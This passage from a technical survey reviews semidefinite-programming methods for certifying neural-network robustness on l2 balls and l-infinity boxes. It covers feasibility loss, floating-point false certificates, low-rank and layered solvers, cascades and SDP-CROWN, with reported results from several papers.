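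Ueda and colleagues found that SDPs for deeper networks tend to lose strict feasibility, which they call interior-point vanishing. To test for it, they maximized the smallest eigenvalue over the matrices that satisfy the constraints. The SDP is strictly feasible exactly when this maximum is positive. They ran 50 test problems per dataset at each depth, using l-infinity boxes around images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels, networks with 20 neurons per layer, and a solver with 512-bit arithmetic.

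On MNIST, the average result fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers it was indistinguishable from zero, and the solver finished only 18% of the problems. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the solver finished 26% of the ten-layer problems, and it finished none of the 16-layer problems on either dataset.

They also tested four networks from earlier verification research and concluded that all four lack strict feasibility. This evidence is weak because they solved only one problem per network, in ordinary precision, and two of the four results were negative, down to −0.00018. The exact answer cannot be negative, because any real run of the network gives an allowed matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is zero. The numerical error was therefore at least as large as the positive values they measured. Three of the four are the two-layer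 networks on which Chiu and Zhang certified hundreds of l2 balls, so any loss of strict feasibility there did not prevent useful proofs.

Ueda and colleagues give two reasons why the interior disappears. The first is inactive neurons. If a neuron's upper bound is zero, the constraints force its diagonal entry in the lifted matrix to be zero, and no matrix with a zero on its diagonal is positive definite. They remove every neuron that a fast verifier can show to be inactive, and attribute the missing interior to the inactive neurons it misses. But a missed neuron still has a positive upper bound in the program, so it can make the interior very small without removing it. For example, ReLU(x − 2) is always off when |x| ≤ 1, yet with any upper bound above zero the relaxation still contains positive definite matrices.

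The second reason is small weights. A matrix's smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed its smallest diagonal entry, and a neuron's diagonal entry is at most

(1 + T)·‖w̃‖²

where w̃ contains the neuron's weights and bias, and T limits the trace of the previous layer's block. One neuron with tiny weights is therefore enough to make the interior thin. The argument carries over to l2 balls, where the limit for the input block is (‖x̂‖ + ρ)² instead of (‖x̂‖ + ρ√n)². However, rescaling the weights to avoid small rows barely helped in their own tests, so small weights are probably not the main cause.

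Tight bounds on hidden neurons are a more likely cause. If the bounds keep an activation between 0.500 and 0.502, its matrix entries must nearly match those of a constant, and the smallest eigenvalue of every allowed matrix is below 10⁻⁶. This fits the results of the five remedies that Ueda and colleagues tried on full-size MNIST images, again with 50 problems per depth. The table shows how often the gap closed to within 10⁻⁶ for two existing SDPs and the two remedies that worked.

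| Layers | SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues | SDP of Batten and colleagues | ReLU equality loosened by 0.01 | Hidden-neuron bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The other three remedies were to replace the ReLU constraints with looser ones based on a leaky ReLU, to rescale the matrix and to rescale the weights. None of them solved more than 8% of the problems at ten layers.

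Ueda and colleagues solved the most problems by removing the bounds on hidden neurons, and they conclude that these bounds do more harm than good. They found that removing them reduced tightness only a little, but they could compare tightness only on problems that every method solved, and the SDP of Batten and colleagues solved almost none beyond eight layers. They also counted solved programs rather than certified images. Without these bounds, Chiu and Zhang's SDP did worse than a linear program at nine hidden layers. Removing the bounds can therefore let the solver finish a program it otherwise couldn't, but with a useless answer.

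The dual bound makes it possible to keep the constraints, because it is valid whether or not the SDP is strictly feasible. A failed run can therefore still yield a proof if its multipliers give a positive corrected bound. If the trace is bounded, some multipliers give bounds arbitrarily close to the relaxation's minimum. Without strict feasibility, though, those multipliers may have to be very large, which magnifies rounding errors in S. A certifier for a deep network could run the solver both with and without the bounds on hidden neurons and keep the better corrected result.

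### Real arithmetic and the deployed network

Even a flawless dual certificate applies only to a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds every operation, usually to 32-bit floating point. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) showed that this difference can produce false certificates. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact rational arithmetic and certifies l2 balls with Lipschitz constants. Because the certifier does no rounding, any failure must come from the network's execution.

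A first search found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none. For most images, the slack in the certificate was far larger than the possible rounding error.

Murray then let an attacker choose the weights. The attacker adds a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers just below one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the signal before the subtraction. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found another image within that radius that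 the network classifies differently. With the same attack, the search refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

An SDP certificate has the same gap, and its tighter bound may leave less slack for rounding error. The eigenvalue correction would probably block this attack by accident, because a single activation of value 10⁶ adds 10¹² to R². A margin of 1 would then stay positive only if λmin were above −10⁻¹², unless the certifier rescaled its variables.

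A larger Lipschitz constant cannot close the gap, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds how far the rounded network can drift from the real one anywhere in the ball. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the drift it receives and adds rounding error of its own, and the certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. If E_ball is the resulting limit on the drift of the margin over the ball, and E_centre the limit at the image itself, the certificate requires

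measured margin − Lρ − E_centre − E_ball > 0

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. The term E_centre appears because the check starts from a margin that the rounded network computed. An SDP bounds the real network's margin over the whole ball directly, so it would need only one of the two terms. Its corrected bound would have to exceed E_ball, with the same check for overflow.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found. It lowered verified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 79.54% to 78.47% on Fashion-MNIST, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the length of its inputs, about 200 times the certified radius, because rounding error grows with the size of the numbers. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring the actual drift at each image raised verified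 accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.52%. With 16-bit execution, the method certified nothing.

Murray also had to ensure that the computed spectral norms were not below the true ones, which matters to an SDP certifier that uses them for R² or for pre-activation bounds. Power iteration, a common method, approaches the norm from below, so it can make a bound too narrow. Murray instead uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix A with AᵀA and approaches the norm from above. He runs it in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven allowance for rounding. For the CIFAR-10 network this took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact arithmetic. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that implements it.

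### Safeguards in the l2 tools

BM-r, Chiu and Zhang's program, includes the eigenvalue correction. It gets its multipliers from a low-rank solver, which alone gives no guarantee, and returns a bound only after computing λmin(S). The user chooses R. The program does not account for rounding error in the eigenvalue, and it assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues report the comparison with PGD as the safeguard for ShenBao. Users can also compute the corrected bound from MOSEK's multipliers without solving the program again. SDP-CROWN has no large slack matrix to correct, but its formula also describes a network in real arithmetic. Murray's limit on the drift depends only on the weights, the image, the radius and the number format, so a user could subtract it from any of these tools' bounds.

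## How can the semidefinite program be solved at lower cost?

SDP verification takes a lot of memory and time because the number of entries in the lifted matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons, and a general solver's running time grows much faster. Since 2020, researchers have tried to shrink the matrix, avoid storing it, or solve fewer programs. They have tested most of these methods only on l-infinity boxes.

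### Where the time and memory go

If a network has n inputs and hidden neurons in total, its lifted matrix has about n²/2 distinct entries. In the worst case, each iteration of an interior-point solver solves a system of about that many linear equations. Storing the system takes memory that grows as n⁴, and solving it takes time that grows as n⁶. Dathathri and colleagues estimated that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

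The worst case is when the number of constraints also grows like n², for example because the verifier limits many individual products. If a program has only a few constraints per neuron, like ShenBao's, the solver can work with one equation per constraint. The time per iteration then grows roughly like n⁴, so doubling the network still multiplies it by about 16.

For an l2 ball, one can shrink the matrix before running the solver if the first layer has fewer neurons than the image has pixels. The image x affects the network only through the first layer's product Wx. If that layer has m neurons, one can choose m perpendicular directions whose span contains every row of W and describe the image by its m coordinates along them. Moving the image perpendicular to all of these directions does not change Wx, so it does not affect the network. The projection of a ball of radius ρ onto these directions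 is again a ball of radius ρ, so the true margin and the SDP bound both stay the same. ShenBao's smaller network would then need 64 input rows instead of 784, so its matrix would have 129 rows instead of 849 and 43 times fewer entries.

ShenBao and the program by Chiu and Zhang both keep one row per pixel. Chiu and Zhang use these rows to limit each pixel to valid values, and removing the pixels would lose those limits. The reduction also fails for a box, because its projection generally has very many faces. It saves nothing if the first layer has at least as many neurons as the image has pixels, which is common in convolutional networks.

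### Low-rank factorisation

Every positive semidefinite matrix P of rank r equals UUᵀ for some matrix U with r columns. If the best P has low rank, a solver can search for U without storing P. Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro proposed this for general SDPs in 2003, and Chiu and Zhang applied it to verification on l2 balls.

U has one row for the constant 1, one for each input and one for each hidden neuron. The first row is (1, 0, …, 0), so the first column of U contains the values x and z. The other r − 1 columns describe how each variable's vector tilts away from the vector e, which represents the constant. Let T be the block of these columns that belongs to the inputs, and tᵢ the part that belongs to neuron i. For one hidden layer with yᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, the main constraints are:

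‖x − x̂‖² + ‖T‖² ≤ ρ²

zᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) + tᵢ·(tᵢ − wᵢT) = 0

Here ‖T‖² is the sum of the squares of T's entries. The inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y are unchanged. When r = 1 there is no tilt, so the relaxation is exact. The solver needs no constraint to keep P positive semidefinite, because UUᵀ always is.

Chiu and Zhang's MNIST networks have 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, so the matrix in the semidefinite program has 985 rows and about 486,000 distinct entries. A factor of that matrix with ten columns has fewer than 10,000 entries.

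However, the constraints now multiply unknowns by each other, so the problem is no longer convex. A solver may stop at a local minimum, where no small change helps but a better solution exists elsewhere. The margin at such a point may be higher than the relaxation's true minimum, so it proves nothing. Chiu and Zhang therefore use the solver's multipliers to test whether the solution is globally optimal:

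1. Run PGD on the image. Put the attacked image and its activations in the first column of U and small random numbers in the others, starting with r = 2.
2. Find a local minimum with a general nonlinear solver, here Knitro, and set any negative inequality multipliers to zero.
3. Build the dual slack matrix S from the multipliers and compute its smallest eigenvalue, λmin. If λmin is not below zero, apart from numerical error, the solution is globally optimal. Return the lower bound, after the eigenvalue correction.
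4. If λmin is clearly negative, add a column to U that contains a small multiple of the corresponding eigenvector, and go back to step 2.

The new column works because the margin plus all the weighted constraint terms equals z₀ + ⟨S, UUᵀ⟩. If ξ is the eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then appending the column tξ changes this total by

t²·ξᵀSξ = t²·λmin(S)

which is negative. Chiu and Zhang prove that the solver can follow this direction, with small adjustments, and lower the margin while still satisfying every constraint. Their theorem requires, roughly, that no relaxed pre-activation is exactly zero, in which case the local minimum has only one set of multipliers.

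Guaranteeing success can require a number of columns proportional to √n, which would cancel much of the saving. But in the experiments, ten columns were always enough to reduce the gap between the solution and its proven bound to about 10⁻⁸.

### What low-rank factorisation achieves on l2 balls

Chiu and Zhang tested 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images on an Apple laptop. The table shows how many images each verifier certified, with the average time per image in brackets, for the network trained on PGD examples and one trained to do well on an LP bound. The low-rank verifier used bounds on the hidden neurons.

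| Training | Radius ρ | Survive PGD | Low-rank SDP | α,β-CROWN | Best LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD examples | 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| On PGD examples | 1.3 | 614 | 569 (38 s) | 399 (94 s) | 25 (10 s) |
| On PGD examples | 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| On an LP bound | 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 641 (10 s) | 411 (16 s) |
| On an LP bound | 1.3 | 612 | 514 (129 s) | 430 (33 s) | 61 (19 s) |
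| On an LP bound | 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98 s) | 316 (64 s) | 23 (20 s) |

On the PGD-trained network at radius 1.0, the low-rank verifier left 12 images undecided, while α,β-CROWN left 102. The low-rank verifier was also faster at the two larger radii on that network. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds and normally runs on a powerful Nvidia GPU, so it might have certified more images on other hardware. Chiu and Zhang describe their method as 5 to 10 times slower than the best LP, but it is about 4 to 16 times slower in the times they report.

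The low-rank verifier's advantage on the PGD-trained network is specific to the l2 ball. When Chiu and Zhang certified l-infinity boxes on the same network, both verifiers certified 791 images at ε = 0.10, but α,β-CROWN took 2 seconds per image and the low-rank verifier took 87. At ε = 0.15, α,β-CROWN certified 535 images and the low-rank verifier 484. On their other two networks, the low-rank verifier certified slightly more boxes but took far longer. Someone who knew only the l-infinity results could easily conclude that the SDP was not worth the extra computing time.

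All these counts come from networks with two hidden layers, and the low-rank verifier was too slow for the convolutional networks that Chiu and colleagues later tried it on. Factorisation also does not speed up the linear programs that supply the bounds on hidden neurons, and their total running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

### Splitting the matrix by layers

In a deep network, the ReLU constraints link only neighbouring layers, so the program never uses the lifted matrix's entries for products of activations from non-neighbouring layers, such as the first and third. In 2021, Batten and colleagues removed these entries by replacing the matrix with a chain of smaller ones, a technique called chordal decomposition. Each small matrix Pₖ contains the pairwise products of the entries of (1, z⁽ᵏ⁾, z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾), where z⁽⁰⁾ is the input. Every Pₖ must be positive semidefinite, and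 neighbouring matrices must agree on the entries they share.

The split does not loosen the bound. Each matrix entry is the dot product of two variables' vectors. Suppose P₁ assigns vectors to the constant and layers 1 and 2, and P₂ to the constant and layers 2 and 3. The two matrices agree on the constant and layer 2, so those vectors have the same lengths and angles in both. Rotating one set can therefore make the shared vectors coincide. The dot products between layer 1's and layer 3's vectors then fill in the missing entries of a single large positive semidefinite matrix.

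For a network with 784 inputs and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, the single matrix has 1,685 rows and 1.42 million distinct entries. After the split, the first matrix has 885 rows and the other eight have 201 rows each, for a total of about 554,000 distinct entries. But the program then needs about 5,000 equality constraints for each 100-neuron layer that two matrices share.

In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) timed programs with and without the split on l-infinity boxes. On a nine-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, the average time per image was 6,717 seconds without the split and 559 with it. With 200 neurons per layer, the times were 48,817 and 906 seconds. The split programs also included linear cuts, and the unsplit ones ran on only 30 images, so these times do not isolate the effect of the split.

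The split works unchanged for an l2 ball, because the ball constraint uses only the input block, which lies entirely in the first matrix. But it saves little on the shallow networks in most l2 experiments. ShenBao's larger network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, so the split would replace its 977-row matrix with one of 913 rows and one of 193. The first matrix is still large because it has a row for every pixel. Using only the input directions that affect the first layer would reduce that matrix to 257 rows.

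### First-order solvers on GPUs

SDP-FO, a solver published by Dathathri and colleagues in 2020, never stores the matrix. It works only on the dual problem, where it searches for multipliers that give a good bound. It is a first-order method, so it improves the multipliers using only slopes and does not solve a large linear system.

SDP-FO computes the slope from the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of the dual slack matrix. It approximates this eigenvector with the Lanczos algorithm, which requires only matrix-vector products. Each product takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network, and standard deep-learning software can compute it by automatic differentiation. SDP-FO then takes a step along the slope and sets any negative multipliers to zero. Its memory use grows linearly with the number of activations.

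Dathathri and colleagues use an exact eigenvalue computation for the final certificate. It takes about 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for the approximation, so it is too slow to run at every step.

The experiments used 500 images per network and l-infinity boxes, with a limit of about 15 minutes per problem on fully connected networks and 3 hours on convolutional ones.

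| Network | ε | Survive PGD | SDP-FO | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 10,000 activations | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 activations | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 20,000 activations | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

On the largest network, SDP-FO certified only about half of the images that survived PGD. Dathathri and colleagues found that this gap widened further as networks grew, and concluded that scaling up would require a better relaxation or better optimisation. The solver's low memory use lets it run on large networks but doesn't ensure useful bounds.

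On small networks, the pre-activation bounds mattered more than the solver. SDP-FO certified 91.0% of the images on a fully connected network trained on PGD examples, up from 82% for the interior-point solver in 2018. Dathathri and colleagues credit the improvement to computing the pre-activation bounds with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. Given the same problems, though, SDP-FO produced slightly worse bounds than the interior-point solver.

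Replacing the multipliers for the input box with the single one for an l2 ball would hardly change the computation needed for a matrix-vector product, because the ball adds only a multiple of the identity to the input block. The developer would also have to compute the pre-activation bounds over the ball. The ball helps slightly with the eigenvalue correction, because it gives a smaller upper bound on the trace of the lifted matrix. If the inputs are centred on x̂ and divided by ρ, their squares add up to at most 1 on an MNIST ball, compared with 784 on the smallest box around it. For ShenBao's smaller network, with its activations scaled to at most 1, the bound on the trace falls from 849 to 66.

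### One program for all rival classes

All the methods so far still solve one program per rival class, so an image from a 100-class dataset can need 99. In July 2026, Boyer and colleagues proposed a single program for all the rivals. They add a variable βⱼ for each rival class j and minimise

f_i(x) − Σ βⱼ·fⱼ(x), where each βⱼ is 0 or 1 and Σ βⱼ = 1

Here i is the true class, and the minimum equals the smallest of the separate margins against the rival classes. To obtain an SDP, Boyer and colleagues add the β variables to the last matrix in the layered chain so that its entries can represent the products of β with the activations.

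With the same cuts, the combined program cannot give a better bound than the worst of the separate programs, because any relaxed solution for the worst rival is also a solution of the combined program, with that rival's β set to 1. The combined program may also have solutions that spread β across several classes. However, a verifier that solves only one program per image can include more cuts in it. Boyer and colleagues derive cuts on products of variables by multiplying pairs of valid linear inequalities. They used 60% or 100% of these cuts in the combined program but only 10% in the separate ones.

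They compared the combined program with two sets of separate programs, one with the product cuts and one without. All three used the layered split. The table gives the number of images certified and the average time per image.

| Network | Combined program | Separate, with product cuts | Separate, without product cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) |
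| MNIST, 200 neurons per layer | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | 92,776 s for one image | 72,136 s for one image |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the combined program made certification feasible where the separate programs took about a day per image. With ten classes, the combined program certified more images on the wider network, but on the narrower one it certified fewer and took ten times as long as the separate programs without product cuts. Most published l2 tests use ten-class datasets, so they would not show the method's full benefit.

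Part of the reduction in computation comes from removing neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the allowed set. A neuron that is always off can be dropped, and one that is always on can be replaced by a linear function of the previous layer. This substitution creates products between layers that are not neighbours. The split matrices do not contain these products, so Boyer and colleagues bound them with linear inequalities. This shortened the solving time of their combined program by more than 60% when always-on neurons outnumbered undecided ones by at least 1.5 to 1, but it also loosened the bound.

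They tested only l-infinity boxes. For a ball, the single trace constraint would replace the per-pixel input constraints in the first matrix. The product cuts and the inequalities for substituted neurons also use each pixel's lower and upper limits. Limits taken from the smallest box around the ball would be valid in both, but loose. Bounds computed over the ball itself would show more neurons to be always on or always off, so the program could remove more of them.

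### Doubly non-negative relaxations

An ordinary SDP relaxation allows the matrix entry for the product of two activations to be negative, although ReLU outputs never are. A doubly non-negative relaxation prevents this by splitting each pre-activation y into a positive part z and a negative part z − y, splitting the inputs the same way, and requiring every entry of the resulting matrix to be at least zero. This brings the relaxation closer to the exact completely positive program, but it at least doubles the number of rows and adds one constraint per matrix entry.

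In August 2026, Hanna Jiamei Zhang, Papalia and colleagues combined this relaxation with a low-rank factor of only two columns in *(DNN)^2*. They tested small random networks with two inputs, each between −1 and 0.1. For 100 networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, their bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the ordinary SDP left clear gaps. On wider and deeper random networks, the two-column solver found the relaxation's global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases.

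The difficulty is proving that the optimum is global. In Chiu and Zhang's program, a local minimum normally has only one set of multipliers, so one eigenvalue computation determines whether it is global. With the extra sign constraints, the multipliers are no longer unique, and those the solver returns may fail the test even though another valid set would pass. Zhang and colleagues search all the valid sets for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of S. This search is itself an SDP of the same size as the one they set out to avoid.

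In their timing test, the two-column solve's running time grew far more slowly than that of MOSEK, which ran out of memory on the largest network. The test used an input set with a single point and networks in which every weight was 1, and it timed only the optimisation. The result is not a proof without the search for multipliers, so the full procedure has not yet been shown to need less computation. Any multipliers that make S positive semidefinite would be enough, and Zhang and colleagues leave a faster way of finding them to future work.

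Their method describes the allowed inputs with linear inequalities, which an l2 version would have to replace with the trace constraint. The bounds would remain valid, but even the completely positive program would no longer be exact, because its solutions are weighted averages of real runs of the network and the trace constraint limits only the average squared distance from the center of the ball. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − √2) is zero everywhere on the unit ball around the origin. An equal mixture of the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) has an average squared length of 1, which satisfies the constraint, but its average output is 0.29. Adding the limits of the surrounding box would not exclude this mixture, because (1, 1) is a corner of that box. The near-exact results on boxes therefore may not carry over to balls.

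### Conditions on selected pairs

Maleki and colleagues instead drop most of the semidefinite condition. They keep only the two-by-two condition, which requires the square of the entry for pq to be at most the entry for p² times the entry for q², and they impose it on selected pairs of variables. A solver can treat these conditions as second-order cone constraints, which take much less computation than a semidefinite condition on the whole matrix.

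Their program starts from the triangle relaxation and adds at most 32 products per hidden layer, prioritising neurons with wide pre-activation ranges and a strong influence on the rival's lead. It constrains each selected product with linear inequalities and a two-by-two condition, and replaces the remaining products with simple interval bounds. Adding products can tighten the bound but never loosen it.

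On an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons and l-infinity boxes of ε = 0.1, the method certified 52.31% of the images and took 0.31 minutes per image. An LP certified 12.31%, and the full SDP certified 86.15% but took 329 minutes per image. Maleki and colleagues also compared their verifier with α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify. In most settings, the two verified accuracies differed by at most two percentage points, and the new method was usually ahead. These small leads could disappear if α,β-CROWN had more than the 12 gigabytes of GPU memory and 120 seconds per property it was given.

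The l2 ball fits this framework well, because ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ρ is a second-order cone constraint. An l2 version would add this constraint and replace the separate limits on the squares of the pixels with one limit on their sum. The linear inequalities for products use the range of each pixel, which the box around the ball can supply. The interval bounds on the omitted products would be the weak point, because if they came from the box, the errors of hundreds of pixels would add up as if each pixel could move by ρ at the same time. A bound that uses the Euclidean length of the omitted weights would avoid this.

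A small example suggests that selecting only some products could work well on balls. The hand calculation for ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the unit ball gave the exact maximum of √2 using only two-by-two conditions, so a program that selected the products x₁z₁ and x₂z₂ would match the full SDP in that case. Nobody has yet shown that 32 products per layer are enough for a trained network on a ball.

### Running the expensive verifier only when necessary

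Many images do not need an SDP. A cascade runs a faster verifier first and uses the SDP only for the images that the first verifier cannot certify. A certificate from any verifier is a complete proof, so each image needs only one.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) describes an l-infinity example on MNIST in which an SDP verifier alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the images. Running an LP verifier first cut the time to 72 minutes and raised the certified share to 36%. In theory, the tighter SDP should have certified everything that the LP did, but its solver often failed to converge, so the LP certified some images that the SDP missed.

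Maleki and colleagues later applied the idea to individual rival classes, in a method called CORE. For each rival, CORE tries an LP, then the cone program and then the SDP, moving to the next rival as soon as one succeeds. If the SDP fails for any rival, CORE stops and leaves the image uncertified. The table shows their results on the network with 500 hidden neurons. "Reduced SDP" means that the SDP stage adds its constraints in steps and leaves out those with little effect on the bound.

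| Method | Certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| SDP alone | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| LP, then reduced SDP, by image | 86.15% | 168.33 |
| Cone program, then reduced SDP, by image | 86.15% | 91.86 |
| CORE | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| CORE with reduced SDP | 86.15% | 45.06 |

The best cascade cuts the running time by 86% without losing any certificates, but the size of this saving depends on a slow baseline. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues reported that their SDP took about 25 minutes per image on networks of similar size.

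Cascades work for any norm, as long as every stage can certify a ball in that norm. The saving for l2 can be estimated from the running times that Chiu and Zhang published. Suppose PGD first removes the images it can break, the low-rank verifier then runs without bounds on hidden neurons, and the slower version with bounds handles only what remains. On the PGD-trained network at radius 1.0, the fast version certified 757 of the 774 surviving images in an average of 28 seconds, which leaves 17 for the slow one. If the average times also held for these 17, the cascade would take about 38% less time than running the slow version on every survivor. The saving would be about 80% on the network trained on an LP bound at the same radius, but only about 19% on the ordinary network at radius 0.7, where the fast version leaves 298 of 485 images unresolved. Hard images probably take longer than average,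 so the real savings would be somewhat smaller.

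## Can a fast verifier gain the precision of semidefinite programming on l2 balls?

Bound propagation overtook the SDP verifiers on l-infinity boxes in 2021. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports higher verified accuracy than SDP methods in about a thousandth of the time. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, according to the page that accompanies its code, the gap between verified error and PGD error was 6 percentage points for Beta-CROWN and 33 for SDP-FO. Beta-CROWN took about a minute per image, compared with two to three hours for SDP-FO.

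On l2 balls, the same program is much less precise than the SDP verifiers at larger radii. Chiu and colleagues published a hybrid tool, SDP-CROWN, in 2025 to close this gap. It keeps most of bound propagation and replaces one constant per layer.

### How bound propagation builds a bound

Bound propagation looks for a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true class's lead over a rival. The lead is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, plus a constant. The verifier replaces each ReLU in this sum with a straight line in its pre-activation y, which lies between known limits l and u. The sign of the activation's weight determines which line is safe:

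- If the weight is negative, a larger activation lowers the lead, so the line must lie above the ReLU. The verifier uses the upper edge of the triangle, u(y − l)/(u − l).
- If the weight is positive, the line must lie below the ReLU. Any line αy with α between 0 and 1 will do.

The result is linear in the layer's pre-activations, which are linear in the previous layer's activations. The verifier can therefore multiply by the weight matrix and repeat the step for each earlier layer until it has a bound g·x + h in terms of the input x, which it can minimise exactly over the ball. It computes the limits l and u beforehand by running the same procedure for each hidden neuron as if that neuron were the output.

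α-CROWN adjusts the values of α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. β-CROWN also splits unstable ReLUs into cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, and certifies the image once every case has a positive bound. This is called branch and bound, and each further split can double the number of cases. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add linear cuts, also called cutting planes.

### The √n loss

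Each line depends only on its own neuron's limits, so the bound must hold for every combination of pre-activations within those limits, and these combinations form a box. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that when a single layer's pre-activations fill a box, α-CROWN's best linear bound has the same minimum as the true function, so it loses no precision. When the inputs lie in an l2 ball, however, the neurons cannot all reach the ends of their ranges together.

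To illustrate the loss, Chiu and colleagues use the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the ball of radius 1 around the origin. This is the earlier hand-worked example with its sign reversed, so the true minimum is −√2, about −1.414. Each input ranges from −1 to 1 and both weights are negative, so bound propagation replaces each ReLU with (x + 1)/2:

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) ≥ −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1

On the ball, the terms in x₁ and x₂ can fall to −0.707, so the bound is −1.707. The constant has to be as low as −1 only because the two sides are equal at the four corners of the box, which all lie outside the ball. A constant of −0.707 would be valid everywhere inside the ball and make the bound exact.

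With n inputs instead of two, the box requires a constant of −n/2, but −√n/2 would be enough for the ball, so the constant is √n times larger in magnitude than necessary. The final bound is off by a smaller factor, (√n + 1)/2, because the linear part is the same in both cases. For 784 inputs, bound propagation gives −406, while the true minimum is −28. In a deep network, this kind of loss can occur at every layer with unstable ReLUs.

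### A new constant from an SDP

SDP-CROWN keeps the slope g that bound propagation has found and computes a new constant, or offset, for the ball. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU layer with output weights c, any slope g and any λ > 0,

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h(g, λ) whenever ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ρ

where

h(g, λ) = −½ · [ λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ ]

φᵢ = min{ cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0 }

The verifier then looks for the λ that makes the offset largest.

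The best possible offset for a given slope is the minimum of c·ReLU(x) − g·x over the ball. To bound it, the proof splits each xᵢ into a positive part uᵢ and a negative part vᵢ, with xᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ and uᵢvᵢ = 0. The ball constraint then contains the parts and their squares but no products between different neurons. The SDP relaxation therefore needs only a three-by-three matrix for each neuron, with rows for 1, uᵢ and vᵢ, and only the ball constraint links the neurons.

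The dual problem has one multiplier λ for the ball constraint and one number μᵢ for each neuron. Its objective is

−½ · [ λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + Σμᵢ ]

and its matrix conditions come down to requiring that λμᵢ be at least φᵢ². The best choice is μᵢ = φᵢ²/λ, which turns the objective into h(g, λ). As with any dual solution, a poorly chosen λ gives a weaker bound but never a false one.

The inequality can also be checked without an SDP. Inside the ball, adding the term (λ/2)(‖x − x̂‖² − ρ²) to c·ReLU(x) − g·x cannot raise its value. The sum separates into one function per neuron, each made of two parabolic pieces that meet at zero. The lowest value of each function is −φᵢ²/(2λ), and adding these values to the remaining constant gives h(g, λ).

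In the two-input example, c = (−1, −1), g = (−½, −½) and x̂ = 0, so both entries of φ are −½ and

h(g, λ) = −½ · [ λ + 1/(2λ) ]

This is largest at λ = 0.707, where it equals −0.707. The bound is then −0.707 − 0.707 = −1.414, which is both the true minimum and the value of the full SDP.

### Where the new offset is exact

For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives the offset

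−ρ‖min{c − g, g, 0}‖

with the minimum taken entry by entry. Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger offset is valid for the same slope. Bound propagation's offset uses the same entries but adds up their absolute values instead of taking their Euclidean length. The sum can exceed the length by a factor of at most √n, which it reaches when all n entries are equal. If only one entry is nonzero, the two are the same and SDP-CROWN gains nothing. At one point the paper says that the improvement is "at least" √n, but its theorem gives √n as the maximum.

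For any other centre, the theorem guarantees a valid offset but not the best one. Consider a single neuron whose input lies between 0 and 2, so that x̂ = 1 and ρ = 1, with c = −1. The ReLU is always on, and bound propagation uses the exact line −x with an offset of 0. With the same slope, the best offset from SDP-CROWN's basic formula is −0.25, so this formula can be worse than the one it replaces. A verifier can avoid this by computing both offsets and keeping the larger. Chiu and colleagues also derive an extension that uses the ball and the separate limits together, and in this example it recovers the offset of 0.

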